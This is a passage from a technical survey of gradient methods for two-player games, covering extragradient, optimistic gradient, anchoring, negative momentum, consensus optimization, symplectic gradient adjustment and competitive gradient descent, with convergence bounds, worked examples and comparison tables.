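In an experiment with ten parameters per player and κ = 100, Mokhtari and colleagues confirmed that extragradient and optimistic gradient both converge linearly on a bilinear game, somewhat more slowly than the proximal step. They also rewrote a regularised linear regression as a two-player game and tuned each method's step size. Both methods beat simultaneous descent and stayed closer to the proximal method's path.

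### Last-iterate rates for monotone games

If F is only monotone, some directions may have neither damping nor much interaction, and no single linear rate covers all such games. The guarantees are instead bounds that fall with the number of steps T and depend on L and on D, the distance from the starting point to an equilibrium.

For extragradient with η below 1/L, the argument starts from the fact that every step reduces the squared distance to the equilibrium by at least

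η²(1 − η²L²)‖F(z)‖²

On xy the reduction is exactly this amount. The squared distance starts at D² and cannot become negative, so the values of ‖F‖² along the run add up to at most D²/(η²(1 − η²L²)). At least one of the first T points therefore has ‖F‖² no larger than D²/(η²(1 − η²L²)T).

That guarantee applies to the best iterate, and a developer might not know which one that is. Extending it to the last iterate requires showing that the gradient norm doesn't rise again. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* by also assuming that J is Lipschitz. Their step size had to shrink as the Lipschitz constant of J grew.

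Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel (2021), in *Extragradient Method*, removed that assumption. They proved that the gradient norm never increases from one step to the next if η is at most 1/(√2L). At the largest such step size, the last iterate satisfies

‖F(z_T)‖² ≤ 4L²D²/(T + 1)

They found the proof with the help of a computer. They wrote the search for the worst possible game as an optimisation problem, then read off which inequalities its solution used. They also found in numerical tests that the norm can rise when the real step is shorter than the trial step, a variant other researchers use to handle noisy gradients.

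For optimistic gradient, Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel (2022), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities*, proved the bound

‖F(z_T)‖² ≤ 123L²D²/(T + 32)

for η = 1/(3L). The constant is about 30 times as large as the one for extragradient, but this compares two proofs rather than two algorithms, and on xy optimistic gradient is the faster of the two.

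The bound applies to a slightly different point from the one that most code stores. Popov's original form keeps a base point zₜ and a trial point wₜ:

wₜ = zₜ − ηF(wₜ₋₁)

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − ηF(wₜ)

Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel show that the trial points wₜ follow the one-line optimistic update exactly. The last-iterate bound applies to the base points. A developer can recover a base point by adding ηF(wₜ₋₁) to the stored parameters wₜ, although the gradient norms at the two points are similar anyway.

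Strategies that are probabilities are constrained. Suppose the generator's best strategy is to plant only logical gaps, so the probability p of an arithmetic slip is zero at the equilibrium. The gradient there may still push p below zero, so ‖F‖ can stay positive however accurate the solution is. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, instead measured the part of F that the constraints do not block, which they call the tangent residual. With a projection back onto the allowed set after each step, both rules reduce this residual at the rate 1/√T for any convex set of strategies.

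Cai and colleagues also discuss an earlier linear rate for optimistic gradient on bilinear games whose strategy sets have flat faces, such as sets of probabilities. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − c, where c depends on the game. Because c can be exponentially small in the number of options, the 1/√T bound may be more informative for any realistic number of steps.

### Gradient norm and duality gap

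One paper may report a convergence rate of 1/T for an algorithm while another reports 1/√T for the same algorithm. Often the two results are equivalent but use different measures of error.

For a loss f that is convex in x and concave in y, any alternative strategies x′ and y′ satisfy

f(x, y′) − f(x′, y) ≤ F(z) · (z − z′)

where z′ = (x′, y′). The left side, at its largest, is the duality gap. The right side is at most ‖F(z)‖ times the distance between z and z′. If ‖F‖² falls like 1/T, then ‖F‖ falls like 1/√T, and so does the bound on the gap.

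The inequality also shows why the alternatives x′ and y′ must be bounded when computing the gap. If the game xy is unbounded, the opponent can gain without limit against any nonzero x by choosing a huge y. Researchers therefore restrict x′ and y′ to a ball of radius about D around the equilibrium. The gradient norm needs no such ball and is easier to measure. Yoon and Ryu (2021) note in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* that it also remains meaningful when the game is not convex-concave.

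In the worst case, the averaged iterates converge faster than the last iterate. *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) proves that the averaged iterates of both rules approach the equilibrium value at a rate of 1/T. Golowich and colleagues prove that extragradient's last iterate cannot be guaranteed to converge faster than 1/√T in the duality gap across all monotone games. For neural networks, however, averaging has the problems described earlier.

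In the game νxy, with an interaction strength ν below 1, T extragradient steps reduce an initial distance D from the equilibrium to about D exp(−½η²ν²T). The gradient norm is ν times the remaining distance. A strong interaction makes the distance shrink quickly, and a very weak one makes the gradient small from the start, so the worst case lies in between. The gradient norm at step T is largest when ν = 1/(η√T), where it is about 0.61D/(η√T).

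With η = 0.5 and T = 10,000, this worst value of ν is 0.02. At the end of the run, the parameters are still at 61 percent of their starting distance from the equilibrium. The gradient norm is small, about 0.012D, mainly because the payoff changes little in that direction. A last-iterate bound on ‖F‖ or on the gap therefore does not guarantee that the parameters are close to the equilibrium.

The lower bound is consistent with newer results that prove a rate of o(1/√T) for extragradient's last iterate, meaning that the error multiplied by √T goes to zero. Shen and Kılınç-Karzan (2026) list two such papers, from 2024 and 2026, in *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities*. The lower bound uses a different game for each T, while the newer results apply to a fixed game as T grows. In the example, ν = 0.02 is the worst strength only at T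 = 10,000. If ν stays at 0.02, every further 10,000 steps multiply the remaining distance by another 0.61, which is eventually far faster than 1/√T.

Shen and Kılınç-Karzan obtained the o(1/√T) rate without knowing L. Their method adjusts the step size using observed gradients, and a version that tests each step before accepting it requires F to be only locally Lipschitz. Not needing L is useful in convex-concave problems, where L is often hard to estimate and a cautiously high guess makes every step too small.

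### Anchoring to the starting point

For the duality gap, the 1/T rate of the averaged iterates is the best that any method based on gradients can achieve. For the squared gradient norm, *Fast Extra Gradient Methods for Smooth Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2021) points out that 1/T leaves room for improvement. Yoon and Ryu reached 1/T² by adding a pull towards the starting point z₀ to both halves of the extragradient step:

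z′ = zₖ + βₖ(z₀ − zₖ) − ηF(zₖ)

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + βₖ(z₀ − zₖ) − ηF(z′)

The strength of the pull is βₖ = 1/(k + 2), so it weakens with each iteration. With η = 1/(8L), the last iterate satisfies ‖F(zₖ)‖² ≤ 260L²D²/(k + 1)². A version whose step size starts at 0.618/L and declines to about 0.437/L lowers the constant from 260 to 27. Yoon and Ryu also proved that no deterministic gradient-based method can improve on the 1/k² rate by more than a constant factor.

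It may seem odd that pulling the parameters back to where they began speeds up convergence. Sohrabi, You and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method*, explain it as temporary damping. A gradient step with an anchor is the same as an ordinary step on

F(z) + (βₖ/η)(z − z₀)

and this modified game gradient is strongly monotone with constant βₖ/η. The added term resembles weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, except that it is centred on the starting point. A penalty of constant strength would shift the equilibrium towards z₀. Because βₖ goes to zero, the shift disappears in the end.

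The damping helps in directions where the game itself provides little pull, but it slows convergence elsewhere. On xy with a constant step size of 0.1, the anchor holds the iterate at a distance of about βₖ/η from the origin, which is 1 percent of the starting distance after 1,000 steps and 0.5 percent after 2,000. Plain extragradient reaches 0.7 percent and 0.005 percent at the same step counts, because it converges linearly on this game and the anchored version loses that rate.

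Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel similarly object that the optimal anchored methods need tuning to the type of game, whereas extragradient and optimistic gradient converge linearly on strongly monotone games without any change to their settings. They also warn that an anchor can make a bad stationary point attractive when F is not monotone. In their example, a three-layer linear network has a stationary point where all weights are zero and the network has learned nothing. Anchored extragradient converges to this point when started nearby, but extragradient and optimistic gradient without an anchor escape it from almost every starting point.

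Anchoring also works with one new gradient per step. Sohrabi and colleagues added an anchor to optimistic gradient and proved a bound of 264L²D²/(k + 6)² with a nearly constant step size. An earlier anchored version of Popov's method had the same 1/k² rate but a more complicated step-size rule. Sohrabi and colleagues' main advance is for noisy gradients.

### Negative momentum

Momentum adds a multiple β of the last movement to each step. In ordinary minimisation a positive β speeds up training, but on xy it makes simultaneous steps diverge. Negative momentum subtracts part of the last movement instead. It needs no extra gradient computation and requires storing only the previous parameters.

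Until recently, proofs of global convergence for this method covered bilinear and strongly convex-concave games but not convex-concave games in general. Shugart, Wang and Altschuler (2026), in *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization*, closed the gap for alternating updates:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η∇ₓf(xₜ, yₜ) + β(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η∇ᵧf(xₜ₊₁, yₜ) + β(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

For η = 1/(5L) and β = −½, they proved that the average of ‖F‖² over the first T iterates is at most 300L²D²/T. The average is over the squared gradient norms, so the parameters don't need to be averaged. The bound holds in expectation for an iterate picked uniformly at random from the run, but it is not a last-iterate result, so the final iterate could in principle be worse.

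In the strongly convex-concave case, Shugart and colleagues give a last-iterate bound in which the number of steps is proportional to κ, as it is for extragradient. Both results require the players to alternate updates. When they update simultaneously, gradient steps with momentum diverge on xy at every setting, and in strongly convex-concave games they need at least on the order of κ¹·⁵ steps.

The method is simple to add to an alternating run, but on xy its proven setting, β = −½, damps the rotation less than a third as fast as optimistic gradient at equal step sizes. For small η, each round of updates multiplies the squared distance by about 1 − 0.3η², compared with 1 − η² for the other two rules. With η = 0.1, about 23 percent of the distance remains after 1,000 steps.

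The table compares the proven bounds when F is monotone. The last column gives the number of joint gradients after which each bound guarantees ‖F‖ ≤ LD/100. These are worst-case figures, and a given game may need far fewer.

| Update | Joint gradients per step | Bound on ‖F‖² after T steps | Gradients for ‖F‖ ≤ LD/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extragradient | 2 | 4L²D²/(T + 1) | 80,000 |
| Optimistic gradient | 1 | 123L²D²/(T + 32) | 1.23 million |
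| Anchored extragradient, constant step | 2 | 260L²D²/(T + 1)² | 3,200 |
| Anchored extragradient, varying step | 2 | 27L²D²/((T + 1)(T + 2)) | 1,000 |
| Anchored optimistic gradient | 1 | 264L²D²/(T + 6)² | 1,600 |
| Alternating negative momentum | 1 | 300L²D²/T, averaged over the run | 3 million, for a typical iterate |

### Optimism for one player: the augmented Lagrangian

Sometimes only one of the two players needs the correction, as in constrained training, where a model's parameters x are trained to minimise a loss f(x) subject to a requirement h(x) = 0. The standard approach introduces a multiplier m, a number that weights violations of the requirement, and turns the problem into a game on the Lagrangian f(x) + m·h(x). Gradient descent on x lowers this function, and gradient ascent on m raises it. Both x and m often oscillate, with x moving in and out of the allowed region.

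Developers commonly reduce the oscillation by making only the multiplier's update optimistic:

mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + ηh(xₜ) + ω(h(xₜ) − h(xₜ₋₁))

Here ω weights the change in the violation. An older remedy, the augmented Lagrangian method, keeps plain ascent for the multiplier and adds a penalty ½c·h(x)² to the loss. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proved that for equality constraints the two methods produce identical model parameters at every step if ω = c and the multipliers start from suitably matched values.

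The reason takes two lines of algebra. With the penalty, the gradient for the model is ∇f + (m + c·h)∇h, so the model in effect responds to the price nₜ = mₜ + c·h(xₜ). After the model moves to xₜ₊₁, the multiplier rises by ηh(xₜ₊₁), and the effective price becomes

nₜ₊₁ = nₜ + ηh(xₜ₊₁) + c(h(xₜ₊₁) − h(xₜ))

This is the optimistic update with ω = c. Both methods therefore give the model the same gradients, and the result holds for any first-order optimizer the model uses, including Adam.

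The game xy is a Lagrangian for the problem of minimising zero subject to x = 0, with y as the multiplier. Optimism for y has the same effect on x as adding ½ωx² to the loss. In the continuous flow, the eigenvalues of J become ½(ω ± √(ω² − 4)), which are complex for ω < 2 and real for ω ≥ 2, so the circling stops at ω = 2. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien proved that such a threshold exists near any strict local solution that meets standard regularity conditions. They also showed that raising ω far above the threshold makes the problem ill-conditioned, which can slow convergence. In the game xy, one eigenvalue falls towards zero roughly as 1/ω.

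The equivalence holds under narrower conditions than their paper's title suggests. For inequality constraints, where the multiplier cannot be negative, the two methods follow different paths and share only the same locally stable solutions. The equivalence also requires exactly one first-order step of the model per multiplier update. If the model takes several steps while the multiplier is fixed, only the first includes the effect of the penalty.

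The result also does not apply to two neural networks trained against each other, because it depends on the multiplier entering the loss linearly, so that the multiplier's gradient is the violation h(x). When a language-model run has such a multiplier, for example to keep a policy within a fixed distance of a reference model, applying optimism to the multiplier requires storing only one extra number, the previous violation, and leaves the model's optimizer unchanged.

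## Consensus optimization and symplectic gradient adjustment

Extragradient and optimistic gradient reduce rotation by changing where or when they evaluate F. Consensus optimization and symplectic gradient adjustment evaluate F at the current point and add a second-derivative term. The weight on that term is set separately from the step size, so a developer can make the correction strong without taking large steps.

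### The two correction terms

Since F is zero at an interior equilibrium, one could ignore the losses and simply minimise ½‖F‖², the quantity that gradient flow conserves in a Hamiltonian game. Its gradient is JᵀF. Mescheder and colleagues found that this worked poorly in practice. It can stop at a local minimum of ½‖F‖² where F is not zero, or at an equilibrium-like point that is unstable. They therefore kept F and added the new gradient with a weight γ:

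w ← w − η(F + γJᵀF)

This amounts to adding γ·½‖F‖² to both players' losses. The name consensus optimization refers to this shared term.

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, proposed symplectic gradient adjustment, which uses only the antisymmetric part of J:

w ← w − η(F + λAᵀF)

"Symplectic" is a term from the geometry of Hamiltonian mechanics. Gemp and Mahadevan found the same rule independently in 2018 and called it crossing-the-curl.

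In a zero-sum game where x minimises f and y maximises it, the symplectic correction for x is λ times the gradient, with respect to x, of ½‖∇ᵧf‖². This correction moves each player towards points where its opponent's gradient is smaller. Consensus optimization adds a term that also reduces the norm of each player's own gradient.

To first order in η, extragradient and optimistic gradient both follow F − ηJF, which equals F + ηAᵀF − ηSF because Aᵀ = −A. All four rules therefore include AᵀF, but they weight it differently and treat S differently.

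### Why Jᵀ turns an orbit inwards

On xy, S is zero, so the two new rules coincide when γ = λ. There F = (y, −x) and JᵀF = (x, y), which is the position itself. Each step subtracts ηγ times the position and multiplies the distance to the origin by

√((1 − ηγ)² + η²)

With η = 0.1 and γ = 1 this is √0.82, or about 0.906, so the distance shrinks by about 9.4 percent a step. From (1, 0) the path goes to (0.9, 0.1) and then to (0.8, 0.18). Reducing the distance to a thousandth takes 70 steps, compared with about 1,390 for extragradient at the same step size.

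J turns the displacement from the origin by a right angle, so F points along the circle. Jᵀ turns vectors by a right angle the other way, so applying it to F gives back the displacement. Subtracting the displacement moves the pair towards the origin.

A similar argument applies to any game with linear F. If d is the displacement from a point where F = 0, then F = Jd and the correction is JᵀJd. The dot product of the correction with d is ‖Jd‖² = ‖F‖², which is never negative. The consensus correction therefore pulls towards every such point, including points that both players should leave.

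Strong interactions limit the step size. On σxy, where σ is the interaction strength, both rules converge when

η < 2γ/(1 + γ²σ²)

For γ = 1, the limit is 1 at σ = 1, 0.2 at σ = 3 and 0.054 at σ = 6. At a fixed γ, the limit falls as 1/σ² for large σ, whereas the limit for extragradient falls as 1/σ.

A large γ can still help when weak interactions determine the speed of convergence. An example is the earlier game with two copies of xy, one of strength 1 and one of strength 0.1. With γ = 10 and η = 0.19, either rule halves the squared distance in about 18 steps, while extragradient at its best step size needs about 70.

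### When consensus converges to the worst point

Letcher and colleagues demonstrate the danger with a potential game in which both players have the loss −½a(x² + y²), with a > 0. The origin is the worst point for both of them, and plain gradient steps move away from it. Here F = −a(x, y) and J is −a times the identity, so

F + γJᵀF = a(γa − 1)(x, y)

When γ exceeds 1/a, the consensus step points towards the origin, which is the worst point. With a = 2, γ = 1 and η = 0.1, each plain step increases the distance from the origin by 20 percent, while each consensus step reduces it by 20 percent.

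Symplectic gradient adjustment leaves this game alone because J is symmetric. A is therefore zero, and the update is ordinary gradient descent.

The failure also occurs in zero-sum games. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, tested the loss −x² + y², where x minimises and y maximises, so both players are again at their worst at the origin. With η = 0.2 and γ = 1, consensus optimization converged to the origin, while the other methods they tested moved away. When they multiplied the loss by 3, consensus optimization diverged too. The formula above shows that the correction still points the wrong way, toward the origin, but overshoots it, so each step lands on the opposite side, five times as far away.

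Consensus optimization can also stop where F is not zero. Suppose a single player minimises −e⁻ˣ. The slope, e⁻ˣ, is always positive, so gradient descent keeps lowering x and the loss. With γ = 1 the consensus direction is e⁻ˣ − e⁻²ˣ, which is zero at x = 0, and nearby runs settle there even though the slope is 1. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) lists these spurious points of attraction as a drawback of the method.

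The symplectic rule cannot create new stopping points. For every vector v, v and Aᵀv are perpendicular, so the squared length of v + λAᵀv is ‖v‖² + λ²‖Aᵀv‖². The adjusted direction is therefore zero only where F is zero.

### Five requirements and the sign of λ

Letcher and colleagues set out five requirements for an adjusted direction G. Here h = ½‖F‖², so ∇h = JᵀF, and c is a positive constant that may differ from line to line.

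1. In every game, G · F = c‖F‖², so the adjustment never reverses the original direction.
2. In a potential game with potential φ, G · ∇φ = c‖∇φ‖².
3. In a Hamiltonian game, G · ∇h = c‖∇h‖².
4. Where S is positive definite, as it can be near a stable point, the angle between G and ∇h is no larger than the angle between F and ∇h.
5. Where S is negative definite, as near a point that both players should leave, that angle is no smaller.

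Plain gradient steps meet all of these conditions except the third. Consensus optimization meets only the third and fourth. The symplectic rule meets the first two for any positive or negative λ and the third for any positive λ, so the sign of λ can be chosen to meet the last two.

The sign matters when a weak repelling force meets strong rotation. In Letcher and colleagues' example, the losses are −½εx² − xy and −½εy² + xy, with a small ε > 0. Plain steps spiral away from the origin, but the adjusted direction is

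(λ − ε)(x, y) + (1 + ελ)(−y, x)

and any λ above ε pulls the players in. With ε = 0.05, λ = 1 and η = 0.1, the distance to this unstable point shrinks by 8.9 percent a step.

To prevent this, Letcher and colleagues choose the sign of λ so that

λ (F · ∇h)(AᵀF · ∇h) ≥ 0

The first product equals FᵀSF, which is positive near a stable point and negative where S is negative definite. The second product is positive when the correction has a positive component along ∇h. In the example, the first product is negative and the second is positive, so the rule sets λ = −1 and the distance grows by 10.9 percent per step.

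The published algorithm weakens this protection. It divides the product of the two dot products by the number of parameters and adds 0.1 before taking the sign, which favours positive λ. Near a stationary point, the product shrinks with the fourth power of the distance, so the constant determines the sign. In the example, λ turns negative only beyond a distance of about 1.41, and a run that starts within that distance still converges to the unstable point. Lowering the constant to 0.0001 reduces the distance only to about 0.25.

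Letcher and colleagues also use the sign of FᵀSF to correct consensus optimization. Their aligned version adds JᵀF when FᵀSF is positive and subtracts it when FᵀSF is negative. This version avoids the worst point in the potential game above, but slows ordinary minimisation. With γ = 1, a loss with curvatures 1 and 0.01 behaves as if its curvatures were 2 and 0.0101, so their ratio rises from 100 to 198.

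### What the convergence theorems assume

The guarantees for both rules are local. They apply when a run starts close enough to the target and η is small enough.

Mescheder and colleagues proved that consensus optimization converges locally to a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game if J is invertible there. No damping is necessary, and γ can be any positive number. The method also reduces the ratio of the eigenvalues' imaginary parts to their real parts. In the penalised game with μ = 0.01, setting γ = 1 changes the eigenvalues from 0.01 ± i to about 1.01 ± i. At the best step size, halving the distance to the equilibrium then takes about two steps instead of 13,900.

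Their stated bound on this ratio is too low for some games. The bound is 1/(c + 2ρ²γ), where ρ is the smallest singular value of J and c measures the relative strength of the symmetric part. For xy this gives 1/(2γ), but the eigenvalues are γ ± i, so the ratio is 1/γ. The same argument does prove a bound of 1/(c + ργ), so the conclusion that a larger γ reduces the ratio still holds.

For the symplectic rule, the target is a stable fixed point: F is zero, J is invertible and S has no negative eigenvalues. Letcher and colleagues proved local convergence for any number of players, whether or not the game is zero-sum, if

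0 < λ < 4/(s_max − s_min)

where s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S at that point. If the curvatures range from 0 to 20, λ must be below 0.2. The condition limits how strongly S and A can interfere with each other, and it is sufficient but not always necessary. When each player has a single parameter, the eigenvalues of (I + λAᵀ)J have positive real parts for every positive λ. Letcher and colleagues also proved that with small λ and η, the rule avoids strict saddles (stationary points where J has an eigenvalue with negative real part) from almost every nearby start.

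In *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria*, Vater, Foglia and colleagues (2025) show that every interior equilibrium of a zero-sum game with invertible J is a stable fixed point. They also prove global convergence for quadratic losses under explicit parameter bounds.

Outside zero-sum games, the two kinds of target can differ. Vater and colleagues give the losses x² + 3xy and y² + 3xy, a case of the earlier game in which the interaction outweighs the damping. The origin is a Nash equilibrium, but J is symmetric and has an eigenvalue of −1, so the symplectic rule is the same as plain descent and moves away from the origin along the line y = −x. Consensus optimization with γ = 2 would change that eigenvalue to 1 and converge.

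Whether the symplectic rule fails here depends on what the developer wants. Letcher and colleagues argue that an algorithm should leave such equilibria because both players can lower their losses by moving together along that line. However, the stable fixed points they prefer can still let one player improve alone. With losses x³ + xy and −xy, the origin is a stable fixed point, but the player controlling x can lower its loss by making x slightly negative. Balduzzi and colleagues had excluded such cases by requiring S to have no negative eigenvalues anywhere in a neighbourhood of the fixed point.

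### Computing the correction

Neither rule requires the full matrix J. For symplectic gradient adjustment, one update goes as follows.

1. Compute F and keep the record of the calculation, so that the software can differentiate it again.
2. Compute JᵀF by differentiating F · u, with a fixed copy of F as u.
3. Compute JF by forward-mode differentiation, which carries a direction through the calculation.
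4. Take half the difference, ½(JᵀF − JF), which equals AᵀF.
5. Choose the sign of λ from the two dot products and pass F + λAᵀF to any optimizer.

Step 2 already gives ∇h, so the sign rule needs no further derivatives. Consensus optimization needs only the first two steps. In a zero-sum game, the symplectic correction needs only the mixed derivatives, which come from differentiating half the squared length of each player's gradient with respect to the other player's parameters.

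According to Letcher and colleagues, the two Jacobian products require two extra rounds of backpropagation. In *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) timed both rules on a small two-player game. A plain step took 0.27 milliseconds, a consensus step 2.52 times as long and a symplectic step 2.67 times as long. The ratios could differ for large language models, because fixed software overheads make up much of the time in such a small game.

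The software must store the extra joint vectors. It must also keep the record of the first backward pass until the second finishes, which adds to the memory for activations.

These rules also require more shared information than optimistic gradient. Computing a player's correction requires the gradient of its opponent's loss and information about how that gradient changes with the player's own parameters. In practice, one developer has to control both models and connect them in one differentiable calculation. A correction can also raise a player's own loss. Letcher and colleagues accept this if it helps the pair settle, but two developers training rival models would have less reason to.

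With mini-batches, a straightforward implementation of consensus optimization is biased. Noise makes the estimated gradient longer on average, so the method also pushes the players towards parameters with less gradient noise. Mescheder and colleagues note that this bias is inversely proportional to the batch size, and that subtracting a multiple of the sample variance removes it. Estimating J on one half of the batch and F on the other also removes the bias.

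Vater and colleagues avoid second derivatives by estimating the mixed blocks of J from changes in the gradient. After each step, they adjust the estimate to better predict the gradient change they just observed. On a small network task modelled on CLIP, which matches images with captions, their method reached losses similar to those of symplectic gradient adjustment in less processor time. But their baseline built the full mixed-derivative matrices, which is unnecessary with the Jacobian products described above, so the speed-up may not hold against the standard implementation.

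These estimated matrices would be impossible to store for a large model, so Foglia and colleagues keep only the most recent changes in parameters and gradients and reconstruct the products from them. Each step in that history still requires two joint vectors, which take up 112 gigabytes for the pair of 7-billion-parameter models.

### Competitive gradient descent

Gradient descent on a single loss minimises a linear approximation plus a penalty on the size of the step. Schäfer and Anandkumar extended this idea to two players by including the interaction in the approximation. At each step, both players face a small local game that contains their gradients, the mixed second derivatives and a penalty of ‖step‖²/(2η). The update is the Nash equilibrium of this local game. For a zero-sum game it is

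w ← w − η(I + ηA)⁻¹F

where I is the identity matrix. Expanding the inverse in powers of η gives F − ηAF + η²A²F and so on. The first term alone is simultaneous gradient descent, in which each player assumes that the other stands still. Adding the second gives the symplectic rule with λ = η, in which each player expects the other to take a plain gradient step. Further terms continue this reasoning about each other's reasoning, and the full inverse is its limit.

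The inverse also makes competitive gradient descent less sensitive to strong interactions, because multiplying by (I + ηA)⁻¹ never lengthens F, whereas multiplying by I + λAᵀ lengthens it more as the interaction grows. On a bilinear game, competitive gradient descent is the proximal point step, so it converges at every positive η.

In the table below, g = ∇ₓf and k = ∇ᵧf are the two gradients of a zero-sum loss f, M is the matrix of mixed second derivatives and C is the curvature of f in x. The second column gives the direction in which player x descends. The last three give the factor by which each step eventually multiplies the distance to the equilibrium on σxy, with η = 0.2 and γ = λ = 1. Schäfer and Anandkumar used the same settings, and the factors agree with which of their runs converged.

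| Update | Direction for player x | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient descent | g | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.56 |
| Symplectic gradient adjustment | g + λMk | 0.82 | 1.00 | 6.32 |
| Consensus optimization | g + γMk + γCg | 0.82 | 1.00 | 6.32 |
| Optimistic gradient, to first order | g + ηMk − ηCg | 0.98 | 1.06 | 2.34 |
| Competitive gradient descent, linearised | g + ηMk | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.28 |
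| Competitive gradient descent | (I + η²MMᵀ)⁻¹(g + ηMk) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

The curvature term Cg has opposite signs in consensus optimization and optimistic gradient. On the loss x² − y², which has no interaction between the players, this term made consensus optimization the fastest method and optimistic gradient the slowest. When Schäfer and Anandkumar multiplied the loss by 3, both methods diverged, while the methods without the term still converged. They concluded that neither sign helps consistently and recommended using only the interaction term.

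Their local convergence theorem covers zero-sum games. It requires that η be at most 1/(18L), where L is the largest curvature of either player's own loss, and that the second derivatives not change too quickly. The theorem holds for any strength of interaction, and stronger interaction improves the proven rate.

Each step requires solving a linear system. Schäfer and Anandkumar use the conjugate gradient method, which takes two mixed Hessian-vector products per inner iteration. They solve the system for only one player, since the other player's move then follows directly, and they start from the previous solution to save iterations. When they counted all these inner computations on a covariance-estimation problem, the method was about as fast as the others at equal step sizes. But it remained stable at larger step sizes, which made it more than twice as fast overall.

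### Later uses

Li and colleagues applied a related correction to groups of agents whose individual interests conflict with the group's. Let F_c be the gradient of the collective loss, the sum of all players' losses in the simplest case, and J_c its Jacobian. Their altruistic gradient adjustment follows

F_c + λ(F + J_cᵀF_c)

with a sign rule for λ modelled on the one above. Since F_c is the gradient of a single function, J_c is symmetric and the collective objective has no rotation to cancel. The method borrows the consensus term and the sign rule for a different purpose, which is to lower the group's loss without ignoring the individual ones.

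The first test of altruistic adjustment was a public goods game, in which two players contribute to a shared pot that grows and is then split equally. The highest possible total reward is 3. Altruistic adjustment reached 2.90, descent on the collective loss 2.81, and symplectic adjustment 2.31, about the same as plain selfish learning at 2.32. The last two results are little evidence of how symplectic adjustment handles rotation, because each player's payoff is a sum of separate terms for the two contributions. The mixed derivatives are therefore zero, and the symplectic rule reduces to plain descent.

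Altruistic adjustment needed fewer steps than descent on the collective loss (1,389 against 3,252 over 50 runs), but its steps were slower, so it took longer overall (1,035 milliseconds against 910). In an experiment with three random seeds on a modified StarCraft II battle with ten agents, it won 92.6 percent of games, 23.6 percentage points more than the next best method.

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) addresses the same conflict between individual and group interests, but takes its inspiration from PCGrad, a method for training one model on several tasks. When two gradients g₁ and g₂ have a negative dot product, PCGrad removes from each the component that opposes the other. For g₁ this gives

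g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

The final update is the average of the two adjusted gradients and requires no second derivatives. Letcher and colleagues had themselves called for first-order alternatives in 2019 because second derivatives are hard to estimate in reinforcement learning.

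## Where the guarantees stop: noisy gradients and non-monotone games

The convergence results described so far assume exact gradients, and nearly all of the global ones also need a monotone F. Neural-network training meets neither condition. Sampling noise can keep a corrected update from converging even on xy. In a non-monotone game, a run that does converge may stop at a point where one or both players could still gain by moving.

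### Equal extragradient steps under noise

Suppose every sampled gradient equals F plus independent noise with mean zero and total variance σ². On xy, the noise from the trial step is scaled by η twice before it reaches the parameters, so it adds η⁴σ² to the expected squared distance from the origin. The noise from the real step adds η²σ². Writing R for the expected squared distance, one extragradient step gives

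R ← (1 − η² + η⁴)R + (1 + η²)η²σ²

Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020) used this recursion in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively* to prove that R stays above some positive value for every schedule of step sizes and every positive σ².

With a constant step size, R levels off at σ²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²). This is 1.02σ² for η = 0.1 and 1.0002σ² for η = 0.01, so smaller steps barely help. They help in ordinary minimisation because the pull towards the minimum scales with η and the added noise with η², but on xy both scale with η². A decreasing schedule also fails. If the squared step sizes add up to infinity, R approaches σ². If their sum is finite, as with 1/t^0.6, the pull fades before the starting distance has disappeared.

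The repair is to use a larger step size τ for the trial and a smaller one, η, for the real step:

z′ = z − τ(F(z) + noise)

z⁺ = z − η(F(z′) + new noise)

On xy the recursion becomes

R ← ((1 − ητ)² + η²)R + (1 + τ²)η²σ²

The pull is now about 2ητ and the noise is still of order η², so R levels off at roughly (1 + τ²)ησ²/(2τ). With τ = 0.5 and η = 0.01, that is about 0.013σ². If both steps are 0.1, the initial squared distance shrinks just as fast, by about 1 percent per iteration, but R levels off 80 times higher.

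To remove the remaining error, η has to decrease faster than τ. With τ falling as 1/t^p and η as 1/t^q, Hsieh and colleagues proved convergence on xy for q > p ≥ 0 and p + q ≤ 1. For more general games they also require 2q > 1 and 2p + q > 1. The last condition controls a bias that arises when F is nonlinear, because the average of F over noisy trial points then differs from its value at the average trial point. A linear F has no such bias, so τ can stay constant while η falls as 1/t, and the expected squared distance then also falls as 1/t. For nonlinear F, they proved a rate of 1/t^(1/3) with p = 1/3 and q = 2/3, provided ‖F‖ is at least a fixed multiple of the distance to the nearest solution.

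These results cover all monotone games with Lipschitz F, and they hold even if the noise variance grows with the squared distance from a solution. In a strongly convex-concave test problem, the larger trial step made little difference to the speed because the problem is damped. In the penalised game with μ = 0.1, extragradient with equal steps of 0.01 levels off at 0.048σ², and smaller steps lower that level further. A run with enough damping from entropy bonuses or reference penalties may therefore not need two step sizes.

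### Noise in the optimistic step

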